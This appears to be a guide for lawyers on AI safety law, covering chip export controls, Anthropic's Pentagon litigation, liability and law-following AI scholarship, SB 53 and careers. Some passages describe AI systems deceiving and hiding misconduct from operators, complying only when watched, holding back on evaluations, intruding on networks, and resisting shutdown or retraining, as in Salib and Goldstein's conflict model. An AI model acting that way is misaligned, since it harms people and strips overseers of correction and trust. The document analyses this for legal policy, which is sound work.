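| Use | Training a language model | A commercial recommender system |
| Start of service | After the rule took effect | If it began before publication, the operator has until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence |

The Singapore address makes no difference, because the rule depends on the ultimate parent. Renting 500 chips in each of two buildings may not help either. Morrison Foerster explains that capacity is combined across "linked data centres", which share resources and balance work as a single system. A cautious lawyer would also count capacity the operator rents to other Chinese customers.

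The operator's counsel should tell the sales team not to start the service, even as a trial, and make any contract conditional on a licence. Counsel then asks the customer for a full ownership chart, a description of the work and the names of anyone else who will use the chips. The operator can't protect itself by not asking, since "knowledge" under the export rules includes awareness that something is highly probable. If the customer wants only 700 chips, counsel needs a contract term that bars the customer from increasing or subletting the capacity, and engineers have to monitor use. A customer that claims to run a recommender system should be willing to let the operator verify that.

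BIS will review the application case by case. A Malaysian operator may doubt that American officials will prosecute it, but it needs Nvidia's next generation of chips, and the US government can cut off that supply. An operator without an American parent also needs a licence for Malaysia itself if it wants more chips now.

Operators that object to the threshold can comment until 19 January 2027. The government could impose the rule before taking comments because the 2018 export control statute exempts such rules from the usual duty to consult. The statute also blocks most ordinary lawsuits against export rules, so for many clients a persuasive comment or licence application is more useful than litigation.

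### Smuggling prosecutions and the defence bill

In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas businessman, Alan Hao Hsu, and his company had pleaded guilty over a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. Prosecutors alleged that people involved had relabelled the chips with an invented brand. On the same day President Trump said he would allow sales of H200s to approved customers in China. His announcement makes a long prison sentence harder to justify to a judge, but it does not give smugglers a defence, because the crime is exporting without a licence.

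Prosecutors in Florida charged four people in November 2025 with sending 400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. In March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two others in a much larger case. The prosecutors alleged that a company in Southeast Asia had bought about $2.5 billion of servers in a scheme to supply China, and that the defendants had used dummy servers to fool auditors. Companies can also face criminal liability. In July 2025, Cadence Design Systems agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million over sales of chip-design tools to a Chinese military university.

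American officials have also examined Megaspeed, a company involved in a reported $12 billion of deals for Nvidia chips. Some of the chips may have gone to China, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026).

Members of Congress usually attach chip proposals to the annual defence bill because it passes every year. In 2025 the Senate's version included the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American buyers before customers in China, but negotiators removed it. Another proposal, the Chip Security Act, would require exported chips to include a way to verify their location.

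### Do the controls slow dangerous development?

Supporters argue that Chinese developers with fewer chips will take longer to build models that could help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction. The Bureau of Industry and Security gives much the same reason for the November rule. The argument is strongest for the largest models, because smaller ones need far fewer chips.

Critics answer that smugglers defeat the controls. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken about 140,000 chips to China in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. At $30,000 each, the $160 million in the Texas case would buy only about 5,000 chips, far fewer than a frontier training run needs. The servers in the New York case would contain tens of thousands. Smuggling on that scale would seriously weaken the controls, but smuggled chips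 cost more, break down without the maker's support and are harder to assemble into one large cluster.

A second objection is that the controls give Chinese chipmakers a protected market. Nvidia has made this argument, and it would gain from looser rules. China was already spending heavily on its own chips before 2022, and separate controls on chipmaking machines slow that effort. But a Chinese company that can't rely on American supply has a much stronger reason to buy from Huawei, so the United States probably gains time from the controls now but loses some influence later.

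Export controls do not restrain American developers, which train the most capable models, and this is the main weakness of the argument that controls reduce catastrophic risk. Delaying AI development in China does much less for safety if American companies or officials use the time to extend their lead rather than to make AI safer.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The dispute that Anthropic described to its investors began with two contract terms, which prohibited the Pentagon from using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until the 27th to accept the wording. Anthropic refused on the 26th, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*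 (2026).

On 27 February President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a "supply-chain risk" and that no military contractor could do business with it. But he also said Anthropic would continue to serve the Pentagon for up to six months, according to Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War "Supply Chain Risk" Designation*.

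The Pentagon relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge its actions under each in a different court. Congress gave the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, exclusive power to review decisions under the 2018 Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. Anthropic challenged the other measures before a trial judge in San Francisco.

| | San Francisco | Washington |
| --- | --- | --- |
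| Statute behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 2018 supply chain act |
| Early ruling | 26 March: judge suspends the measures | 8 April: court refuses to suspend the exclusion |
| Main ruling | 27 August: judge sets the designation aside | 25 September: court upholds the exclusion, 2–1 |

Anthropic argued in both courts that the government had punished it for its views, denied it a fair chance to respond and exceeded its legal authority. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco agreed that the government had retaliated against protected speech. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's record "slim". Lin found that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic and had no articulable basis to think it would sabotage its model, as ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation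 of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported.

The D.C. Circuit was cautious from the start. In April it weighed "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against judicial interference with military AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September the majority held that the 2018 act covers any supplier that might "manipulate" a product so that it fails, whatever the motive. Anthropic said it had no remote switch for Claude, but the judges replied that the company shapes each new version through training and that the Pentagon can't keep using an old one indefinitely. They found that officials had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulation. They also found that late notice had caused no lasting prejudice because Anthropic later had a chance to respond.

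Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" implies deception because it appears in the act beside words such as "sabotage". On that reading, the word would not cover a supplier that openly enforces its terms. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

The Pentagon had a real concern about reliability. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation abroad, although Anthropic said this was a misunderstanding. But officials could have ended the contract and bought another model. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, contrasts that option with the rarely invoked statute they used. The majority's reading of the statute could cover almost any AI developer, since all of them retrain their models and most restrict some uses. If that reading stands, developers will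 find it riskier to keep safety limits in government contracts.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the panel or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On 20 November Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision on the request by that date. The exclusion under the 2018 act therefore remains in force, and Lin's ruling against the parallel designation also stands.

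### Entry routes, clearance and influence

Many export control lawyers start in a large firm's trade department, where they classify products and prepare licence applications. Others start in government, joining either the Commerce Department's legal office or the Justice Department, which they enter through its programme for new graduates or after a few years as a prosecutor. Chip and cloud companies usually want people with that experience. A technical background helps because the answer to a client's question can depend on how engineers connect two data centres.

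Federal legal jobs are generally open only to US citizens, and many national security posts require a *security clearance*, official permission to see secret information. An employer has to sponsor the candidate, and investigators then examine the candidate's finances, drug use and foreign contacts, which can take many months. A lawyer with close relatives in China may wait longer or fail, even though fluent Chinese would be valuable in the job. Clearance also restricts later work, because former officials must often submit writing on related subjects for review before they publish it. A lawyer who hopes to campaign publicly on AI should consider this before accepting a cleared post.

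Private employers usually can't require employees to be US citizens unless a law or government contract demands it. But showing controlled technical data to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export to that person's country. A chip company may therefore need a licence before a staff lawyer who is a Chinese citizen can read certain designs.

The November rule suggests that BIS lawyers are not the best placed to shape chip policy. The agency's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS" (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). BIS lawyers still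 influence how the rule works through guidance, licence conditions and penalty cases. National Security Council lawyers can affect the policy itself, but they hold few posts and a new president can replace them.

Prosecutors choose which smugglers to pursue but have little say over which chips the law covers. Law firms can propose changes in comments to BIS, usually for clients that want lighter controls. In-house lawyers at chip and cloud companies have influence that is more practical, because they help decide how thoroughly the company checks its customers. They can advise the company to refuse a suspicious order that the government would never have noticed.

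## What do legal scholars and rule drafters contribute on catastrophic AI risk?

Litigators and enforcement lawyers have to work with existing rules, few of which deal with a catastrophe before it happens. Legal scholars propose new rules, and drafters turn proposals into wording that a company can follow and a court can apply. Most of the scholarship below concerns US law.

### Damages for disasters that have not happened

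Lawsuits do little to deter a catastrophe that would cost more than the developer could pay. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University in New York, wants to make them a stronger deterrent. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Weil proposes that courts add *punitive damages*, a sum on top of compensation, when an AI system causes a small harm that could easily have been a catastrophe.

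His example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from its operators. The drug causes 100 participants $100,000 of harm each. Suppose the jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each participant would receive another $20 million.

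The result depends heavily on a probability that nobody can measure well. If an expert persuaded the jury that it was 0.02 per cent, the punitive damages would fall to $200 million. Weil answers that regulators have to estimate the same risk, and that a jury at least knows how one system failed.

US courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness. State courts or legislatures could drop that requirement, but they can't remove the constitutional limit on the amount. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. Weil's award is 200 times the compensation. At nine times, the participants would share $90 million instead of $2 billion. Weil says some precedents support high multiples.

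He also favours *strict liability*, under which a developer pays for harm even if it took reasonable care. Courts already apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting. A negligence claimant must identify a precaution the developer should have taken, and deciding not to build the system doesn't count, according to *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's summary of his longer article. Weil argues that strict liability would encourage developers to look for new safety methods, whereas negligence law only expects them to use established ones.

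Weil was answering an article in Lawfare, an online publication on law and security, in which Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued that tort law should mostly fill gaps until regulation arrives. By Weil's account, they worried that strict liability might hinder innovation, that courts adapt too slowly and that irrational developers would ignore the threat of a lawsuit. Weil responded that legislatures could set the rules in advance and make developers buy more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer that underestimated the risk would then have to convince an insurer of its estimate. To encourage innovation, he would subsidise useful AI directly.

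Compulsory insurance avoids the constitutional limit on punitive damages, so it may be the most practical part of the plan. But insurers would probably cap their coverage, and Anthropic has told investors that the whole industry may be unable to cover a catastrophe.

Weil concedes that punitive damages deter little unless small accidents are likely to come first. If only one in ten developers running the risk in his example had such an accident, each would expect to pay $200 million for imposing a $2 billion risk. Companies might also learn to prevent the small accidents without reducing the large risk. Weil would therefore tie the damages to how closely the small accidents are related to the large risk, which the jury would also have to estimate, with difficulty.

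### AI agents that obey the law

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues want developers to design AI agents that refuse illegal instructions. They expect agents to become as competent as human experts at computer-based tasks. An accountant may refuse to forge an invoice, but an agent trained only to please its owner would do it. The risk is greater in government, where a leader who wants to do something illegal currently needs many officials to go along with it but could use such agents instead.

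Most legal duties apply only to people and organisations. O'Keefe and his co-authors propose letting the law impose duties on AI agents without making them legal persons, so the agents would gain no rights.

In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) accepts that giving AI agents duties without personhood makes legal sense, but doubts that training can make their obedience last. An agent might comply during tests and break the law once nobody is checking. Recent incidents suggest that agents could also misjudge the facts. Anthropic's models entered three organisations' systems while writing that they were in a simulation, and a model that knew the hacking statute perfectly could make the same mistake.

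Another objection, raised in the comments on O'Keefe's earlier post, *Law-Following AI 1*, is that an AI system that follows human preferences will obey a law anyway if the law is obviously a good idea. O'Keefe replied that most people would rather live among agents that scrupulously follow the law, and that he meant a defined set of rules, not every law.

The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), where O'Keefe is director of research, developed the idea further at a three-day meeting in August 2025. More than forty scholars from law, computer science and other fields attended, according to LawAI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026). Even an agent that obeyed the law perfectly would leave much of the risk in place, because actions that could lead to a catastrophe, such as releasing an undertested model, are often legal.

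### Rights for AI systems

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, imagine AI systems as capable as people, with goals their makers did not intend. The law would treat such a system as its developer's property, so the developer could switch it off or retrain it at will. The system would therefore have reason to resist, and people would have reason to strike first. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off at peace. Threats of legal punishment would do little to deter the system, because it already expects people to switch it off.

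Some legal scholars propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for injuries, as corporations can. Humans and AI systems could then trade, and the prospect of many years of trade would give each a reason to avoid conflict. These scholars do not rely on a right not to be switched off, because people could not credibly promise to respect it.

In one of their examples, a war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources, and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest. Each side could expect 40 per cent from fighting, so both would prefer any peaceful split that gave each of them more than that. But this reasoning does not guarantee people a good deal. If the AI systems had a 95 per cent chance of winning a war that destroyed only 5 per cent of resources, they could expect about 90 per cent from fighting. Without gains from trade, people could keep at most about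 10 per cent in a peaceful settlement.

Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that rights would help AI systems gain wealth and power, and that a powerful enough system would no longer need to trade. They think only an extremely powerful system could do without trade, and they would withdraw the rights from systems that used their wealth to become more dangerous to people.

Yoshua Bengio, Yuval Noah Harari, Mustafa Suleyman and Max Tegmark worry that giving AI systems rights would make it harder to shut down a dangerous one. Alexander and Simon (2026) argue in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* that US law could allow a reversible shutdown even if an AI system had the fundamental rights of a person, much as it allows quarantine. Permanent deletion would be harder to justify. They add that corporate-style rights don't raise this problem, since a state can dissolve a corporation.

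The state's power to dissolve an AI system weakens Salib and Goldstein's case, because a system that can be dissolved has less reason to count on future trade. Alexander and Simon suggest that when survival is at stake, only the stronger rights of natural persons may reliably secure cooperation, and those rights worry the critics most.

### How wording decides who must comply

Drafters have to decide exactly whom a rule covers. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as a person who has "trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model, using or intending to use more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

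| Company | Covered? | Wording that decides it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start-up with $300 million in revenue trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations | Yes, but not as a large developer | The revenue threshold; an earlier version set it at $100 million, which would have made the start-up large |
| Group with $20 billion in revenue trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations | No | The computing threshold; another 2 × 10^25 operations of its own fine-tuning would bring it in |
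| Company is a third of the way through a training run planned for 2 × 10^26 operations | Probably | "Initiated" and "intends to use" |
| Bank with $10 billion in revenue uses another company's frontier model | No | "Trained"; adding "deploys" could make the bank a large developer |

The last row is easy to get wrong. Glassman writes in a law firm's summary, *California's SB 53*, that the act covers large companies that train, fine-tune or deploy a frontier model. On that reading, thousands of businesses might need a safety framework. In the third row, the company could argue that an unfinished model isn't yet a frontier model, because the act defines one as a model that "was trained" above the threshold. The state's best answer is the act's reference to what the developer intends.

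Drafters test a definition against companies like these, then adjust it as opponents and allies bargain. According to one California Assembly analysis, a committee added the revenue threshold to spare small start-ups. According to a later analysis, amendments raised the threshold to $500 million, dropped mandatory audits and removed the attorney general's power to adjust the definition. The Department of Technology will instead recommend changes each year, starting by January 2027, but only the legislature can make them. California bills usually take effect the following January and need a two-thirds vote to take effect sooner (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*).

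A fixed threshold is easy to apply but also easy to avoid. Some observers worry about a "regulatory cliff", according to Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law*. A developer could stop training just below the threshold. As training methods improve, a model below it could also become as dangerous as one above it is today.

Omissions can matter as much as definitions. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, considers that gap a mistake. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) identifies another gap in state laws, which require developers to report incidents without saying what evidence they must keep. A drafter could require developers to preserve the model version, its logs and any monitoring alerts for a year. The same clause would need to protect any private user conversations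 in those logs.

### The EU's code and Carnegie's proposals

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is an example of drafting outside a legislature. The AI Act sets broad duties and leaves the detail to the code. The Commission's AI Office appointed independent experts to write it. They revised several drafts after comments from nearly 1,000 participants and published the code in July 2025. Anderljung, one of Weil's critics, was a vice-chair of one working group.

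Experts can put more technical detail into a code than most legislators could agree on, and can revise it without amending the act. But no parliament votes on the wording, and companies can decline to sign, as Meta did. Drafters in different places have reached similar answers. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes signs of a consensus on requiring developers to publish safety frameworks.

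Someone also has to decide how to apply a law after it passes. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (10 November 2026) advises California on SB 53. It describes an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early may lock in bad policies and waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 responds by letting developers design their own safety practices, requiring them to disclose the evidence and giving public bodies ways to check it. *Trust but Verify* examines which companies the law should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should decide which incident reports need attention first. It also recommends that California strengthen independent testing, make sure it learns enough about serious incidents and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

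Eight days later, California published recommendations that go further. They would have the state set baseline standards, require independent testing throughout development and let officials order an emergency shutdown, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state could also limit AI systems that design their own successors. To turn these proposals into law, drafters would still have to define "emergency" and decide how quickly a developer could challenge a shutdown order in court.

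### Which ideas reached the statute book

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), an expert report, has had the clearest influence on SB 53. As Lawfare describes, Governor Newsom convened the working group that produced it to recommend an alternative to SB 1047, a broader safety bill he vetoed in 2024. SB 53's opening findings name the group and its report but no law review article, and committee amendments adopted some of the group's recommendations. One of the group's leaders, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, is a legal scholar and former California Supreme Court justice, so legal expertise did reach the statute.

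Gillian Hadfield, a law and economics scholar at Johns Hopkins, may also have influenced California law. In 2019 she and Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed that governments license private organisations to regulate AI. California's SB 813, signed in 2026, lets the state approve private bodies to assess AI systems, but developers don't have to use them. The resemblance doesn't prove that the idea came from her, but she was one of the four outside experts who advised on the November recommendations.

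Weil's proposals have made less progress. He regularly advises legislators, according to Harvard College (2026), but Latham & Watkins notes that SB 53 does not make developers liable for what others do with their models. Winshell (2025) reports in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that the bill lost liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry. According to Moses, SB 813 addresses liability only by making an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" it.

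The other two lines of scholarship have had even less effect on legislation. The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law influence judges, featured O'Keefe and colleagues on its blog, but no frontier AI statute requires law-following agents. Legislators have moved against AI rights. Several US states have passed or proposed laws that deny AI systems legal personhood, according to Alexander and Simon.

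No US court has yet ruled on whether a developer is liable for creating a catastrophic risk, so court judgments are still a poor measure of legal scholars' and rule drafters' influence.

In *What lawyers can do for AI safety*, a barrister's guide, Radzaj (2026) concludes that the bottleneck is "political will, not research". California's record partly supports this, since legislators had liability provisions in front of them and removed them. But the lack of duties on hacking incidents and evidence was also a failure of drafting. Moses cites an estimate that the equivalent of 15 full-time staff work on AI safety legislation in California, so another skilled drafter could make a noticeable difference.

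### Academic and research careers

Candidates for permanent posts at US law schools usually submit a standard form to the Association of American Law Schools in August and have short interviews in early autumn. Schools then invite a few finalists to present a paper to the faculty, and the new professors start the following summer. Most successful candidates have published articles, and many have a doctorate or have spent a year or two in a teaching fellowship, such as Harvard's Climenko or Chicago's Bigelow.

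Students edit most US law reviews and choose the articles. An author can submit to dozens of journals at once, usually in February or August, and use one offer to press a higher-ranked journal for a quick decision. Student editors check footnotes carefully, but few can judge a game-theory model or a claim about how developers train AI, so authors rely on workshops and colleagues for expert criticism. Outside the US, law schools more often expect a doctorate and articles in peer-reviewed journals, and tend to advertise each post separately.

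Legal scholars can also do research without teaching, at institutes such as LawAI. It began at Harvard Law School in 2019 as the Legal Priorities Project, which studied subjects from pandemic preparedness to institutional design before focusing only on AI. Its US team advises on current policy, its EU team studies the AI Act and the code of practice, and its Legal Frontiers team develops longer-term ideas such as law-following AI. Its main offices are in Washington and in Cambridge, England, where its director, Christoph Winter, is an assistant professor.

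LawAI says alumni of its programmes, including its research fellowships, now hold senior roles in the US government, the EU's AI Office, Britain's AI Security Institute, AI companies, universities and think tanks. It also says its work has "significantly shaped" how the EU implements its rules. It does not say how many alumni went into each kind of role or which provisions its work changed.

### Slow journals and safety donors

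Law reviews publish slowly compared with the pace of AI development. Barnett's *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) linked to Salib and Goldstein's draft in August 2024, but the final version of their paper did not appear until June 2026. Weil discussed his draft on the AXRP podcast in April 2024 (*Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*), and the Oregon Law Review plans to publish it in 2027 under a new title. By comparison, SB 53 went from introduction to signature in less than nine months.

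The delay matters less than those dates imply, because scholars post drafts online. O'Keefe and his co-authors released theirs in May 2025, and dozens of scholars were debating it three months later. A legislator can use a draft too, but is more likely to need a two-page memo and a proposed clause within a week. An academic who wants to influence a bill therefore has to do work that does little to help them get a permanent post.

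Much of the money for research on catastrophic AI risk comes from a few donors who already consider the danger serious, the largest being Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Donors can influence the field by choosing which questions to fund, even if they don't dictate conclusions. Professors with permanent university posts are better protected from this influence, but several of these scholars also hold posts at safety organisations. Salib advises the Center for AI Safety and is a visiting fellow at LawAI, where Weil is also a fellow.

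These scholars criticise one another, but mainly over remedies. Ramakrishnan disputed Weil's central proposal and then co-wrote *Law-Following AI* with LawAI's staff, and LawAI republished Weil's reply. Their debates therefore do little to test whether the risk is as large as their funders believe. Scholars who doubt that it is that large would be better placed to find weaknesses in the assumptions.

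Jobs at AI companies and public offices can also affect independence. According to the author notes in *Trust but Verify*, two of its writers have since joined Coefficient Giving, Cuéllar has joined Anthropic, and an adviser on the report has joined OpenAI. Another writer, Michael Chen, now works at California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports that SB 53 requires.

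## How do lawyers and law students move into AI safety work?

AI safety work requires no special licence or degree, so lawyers enter it from law school, private practice or a company's legal department. Most already have useful legal skills, but they usually lack the technical knowledge to notice when a contract, statute or system card describes a model inaccurately.

### How much technical knowledge is enough

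Lawyers rarely need to write code. Vanderbilt Law's *Navigating Different Paths to Legal Careers in AI and Technology Policy* describes a 2025 symposium where panellists recommended a practical understanding of how engineers develop software. Sean Perryman, a former litigator who leads Uber's policy on AI and fairness, compared the task to questioning an expert witness, where a lawyer won't become the "guru" but has to know which questions to ask.

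A developer first trains a model to predict text, adjusting its weights slightly after each batch of examples, then trains it further by rewarding good answers. Nobody writes the resulting behaviour down as rules, so a litigator won't find a line of code that made a chatbot encourage a suicidal teenager. However, the grading instructions used in training may show what the developer rewarded.

An *evaluation* tests a model on set tasks, such as breaking into a practice network. If the model succeeds, it has the ability. Failure is weaker evidence that it lacks the ability, because the testers may have allowed too few attempts or supplied the wrong tools, or the model may have recognised the test and held back.

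A model's behaviour can change after release even if its name stays the same. The developer may retrain it, rewrite its hidden instructions, connect it to new tools or relax its filters. Users also keep finding ways around safeguards. The same question can get different answers even on the same day, because models usually generate text partly at random.

A lawyer can estimate the computing power used in the first stage of training by multiplying the number of weights the model uses for each *token* (a word or part of a word) by the number of tokens in the training data, and then by six. Suppose a model has a trillion weights but uses only 200 billion for each token, and trains on 20 trillion tokens. The result is 2.4 × 10^25 operations, which is below the 10^26 threshold in the state frontier laws, though later training could add enough to cross it. A lawyer who multiplied by all trillion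 weights would get 1.2 × 10^26 and wrongly conclude that the laws apply.

| Work | Most useful knowledge | A question it prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compliance at a company that uses AI | Changes after release | Will the vendor warn us before it replaces the model? |
| Advising developers or whistleblowers | Evaluations | Could the model have recognised the test? |
| Litigation and enforcement | Training and model versions | Which version answered this user, with what hidden instructions? |
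| Export controls | Computing power | Do these two buildings work as a single cluster? |
| Drafting rules | All of these | What happens if staff use the model before its release? |

### What "before deployment" leaves out

If a bill required a developer to "test each model for dangerous capabilities before deployment", a lawyer used to ordinary products might approve that wording, because a product like a toaster can't harm customers before it is sold.

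An AI model can do harm long before its release. Hundreds of engineers may use it for months by then, and a court could decide that this use does not count as deployment. The test itself can be dangerous, as it was when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The clause also requires nothing after release, so a developer could test a chatbot in March and let it run programs on users' computers in May without testing it again.

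A better clause would require a test before anyone uses the model outside an isolated environment, and another before any change to its weights, tools or safeguards that could materially increase the danger. It would also set rules for isolating the tests. The drafter would still need an engineer's help to decide which changes are material, because retesting after every small update would be unworkable.

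### What law schools teach

Courses on AI law cover subjects such as liability and regulation. Training in AI tools teaches students to use them for research and drafting. This is useful in almost any legal job but does little to prepare students for AI safety work.

Published counts mix the two. Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University's law school, catalogued public documents from 128 of the 196 US law schools. By August 2026 he had found optional AI courses or programmes at 66 schools and compulsory ones at 26, according to LawNext's *New Site from Suffolk Law Dean Andrew Perlman Catalogs AI Policies* (2026). He built the catalogue with ChatGPT and has not checked every entry himself.

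In a Bloomberg Law survey from late 2025, 25 of 28 schools said they offered AI-focused courses. The most common subjects were legal ethics, AI literacy, and research and writing, according to ABA Journal's *Law schools beef up artificial intelligence skills training*. Schools that offered such courses were probably more likely to respond. A 2024 American Bar Association survey had the same weakness. LawNext's *Remember That ABA Survey of Law Schools with AI Classes* (2024) pointed out that the survey's widely reported figure of 55 per cent represented just 16 schools.

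In spring 2027 Columbia will teach *The Law of Artificial Intelligence*, a two-credit course that explains neural networks, training, chips and agents before applying that knowledge to liability and national security. Boston University offers an elective, *Topics in the Application of AI to the Law*, on liability, evidence and regulation, and a separate certificate on AI in legal practice. Compulsory AI courses at law schools tend to focus on using AI tools. Washington and Lee, for example, built its one-credit course around Harvey's software (Speck, 2026, *Washington & Lee Requires AI Training Before 1L Classes Begin*).

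Fewer courses focus on the most capable models. Harvard Law School's *Debates On Frontier Artificial Intelligence Governance*, taught in spring 2026, was meant for students planning to work in technology companies, related nonprofits, government or technology law. A course on AI law may have little to do with catastrophic risk. Duke Law's *Advanced Topics in AI Law and Policy*, also taught in spring 2026, focused on mental privacy and psychological wellbeing, and Texas Law's *The Law of Artificial Intelligence* covers consumer protection, competition and content moderation.

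Students can also learn by working on current problems. UCLA Law's *Harnessing our strengths to meet the AI revolution* describes a lab whose students researched deepfakes with groups including Tech Justice Law, which has helped families sue OpenAI. A student whose school offers nothing suitable could propose a supervised project based on Frazier's *A template syllabus*, a free 16-week course on catastrophic AI risk. Its main assignment includes a memo to a named official and a ten-minute pitch.

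### Certificates, fellowships and short courses

The table covers the main routes outside ordinary legal jobs. The fellowship entries come from LawAI's *Summer Fellowship (US)*, *Seasonal Fellowships* and *Summer Research Fellowship (EU Law)*. The bootcamp entry comes from ML4Good (2026), a nonprofit that trains people for AI safety work, and the forum entry comes from LawAI's *Cambridge Forum on Law and AI*.

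| Route | Length | Cost or pay | Selection | Known outcomes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IAPP's AI governance certificate | Self-study and an exam | Roughly $650–800 for the exam | Open to anyone | Holders earn more, but perhaps for other reasons |
| LawAI fellowship, US law | 10 weeks | Pays $2,000 a week, plus $10,000 for relocation | Application and two interviews | Commerce Department, AI companies, think tanks |
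| LawAI fellowship, EU law | One summer | Pays £1,000 a week, plus £7,000 for relocation | Needs EU legal study or practice | EU AI Office, AI companies, think tanks |
| Federal clerkship | Usually a year | Salaried | Very competitive | Most kinds of legal career |
| Justice Department honours programme | Usually a longer-term job | Salaried | New graduates and recent clerks | Government practice |
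| ML4Good governance bootcamp | 8 days | Free except travel | About 20 places | European Commission, UK AI Security Institute |
| Cambridge Forum | 5 days | Free, including travel | About 50 places | None published |

The certificate is most useful to lawyers who want jobs in corporate governance, where employers recognise it. It is weak evidence that someone can judge a frontier model's safety tests.

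LawAI's fellowships offer much more, including a mentor and the chance to finish a piece of work. LawAI doesn't publish an acceptance rate, but it receives too many applications to give individual feedback. Neither LawAI nor ML4Good reports what share of its alumni found safety jobs, so readers can't judge a typical participant's chances of finding one from their lists of impressive employers.

Clerks research cases and draft opinions for a judge, which teaches them how courts handle technical evidence. Mackenzie Arnold, LawAI's director of US policy, clerked on the Third Circuit, according to LawAI's *Practical legal analysis for AI policy*. The Justice Department's honours programme trains government litigators, but relying on it alone is risky because the department withdrew offers to new recruits during the 2025 hiring freeze.

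ML4Good is also launching a European Seminar on Frontier AI and Law for privacy, compliance and in-house lawyers, which has no record of placing anyone yet. A weekend event can be enough to test an interest. *Katalina Hernandez's Quick takes* described one in advance, the AI Safety Law-a-thon of October 2025, where each team would pair a lawyer with a technical safety researcher.

### Research or implementation?

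Katalina Hernandez, a privacy and AI governance lawyer who is helping to organise the seminar, thinks the safety field pushes lawyers towards policy research and neglects those who put laws into practice. In *Musings from a Lawyer turned AI Safety Researcher shortform*, she writes that the people who assess AI risk inside companies are often privacy and compliance staff who have never encountered AI safety ideas. When she spoke about technical safety at an IAPP event, the audience was friendly but struggled to follow.

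The available programmes support her complaint, since LawAI's fellows mostly write articles and policy briefs or help with its research. But the privacy profession pays some attention to the subject. Lawyers from Anthropic and OpenAI spoke about safety regulation at an IAPP conference in October 2025, although the programme for IAPP's *Like Day and Night* (2025) defined safety risks broadly enough to include data breaches.

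Some people in the safety field reply that experienced professionals often arrive eager to apply their usual methods. They think newcomers who acted too quickly may have done harm, so the field needs people who have developed their skills elsewhere but will rethink from scratch how to use them. They also argue that if very dangerous AI is close, only a few companies' decisions will matter.

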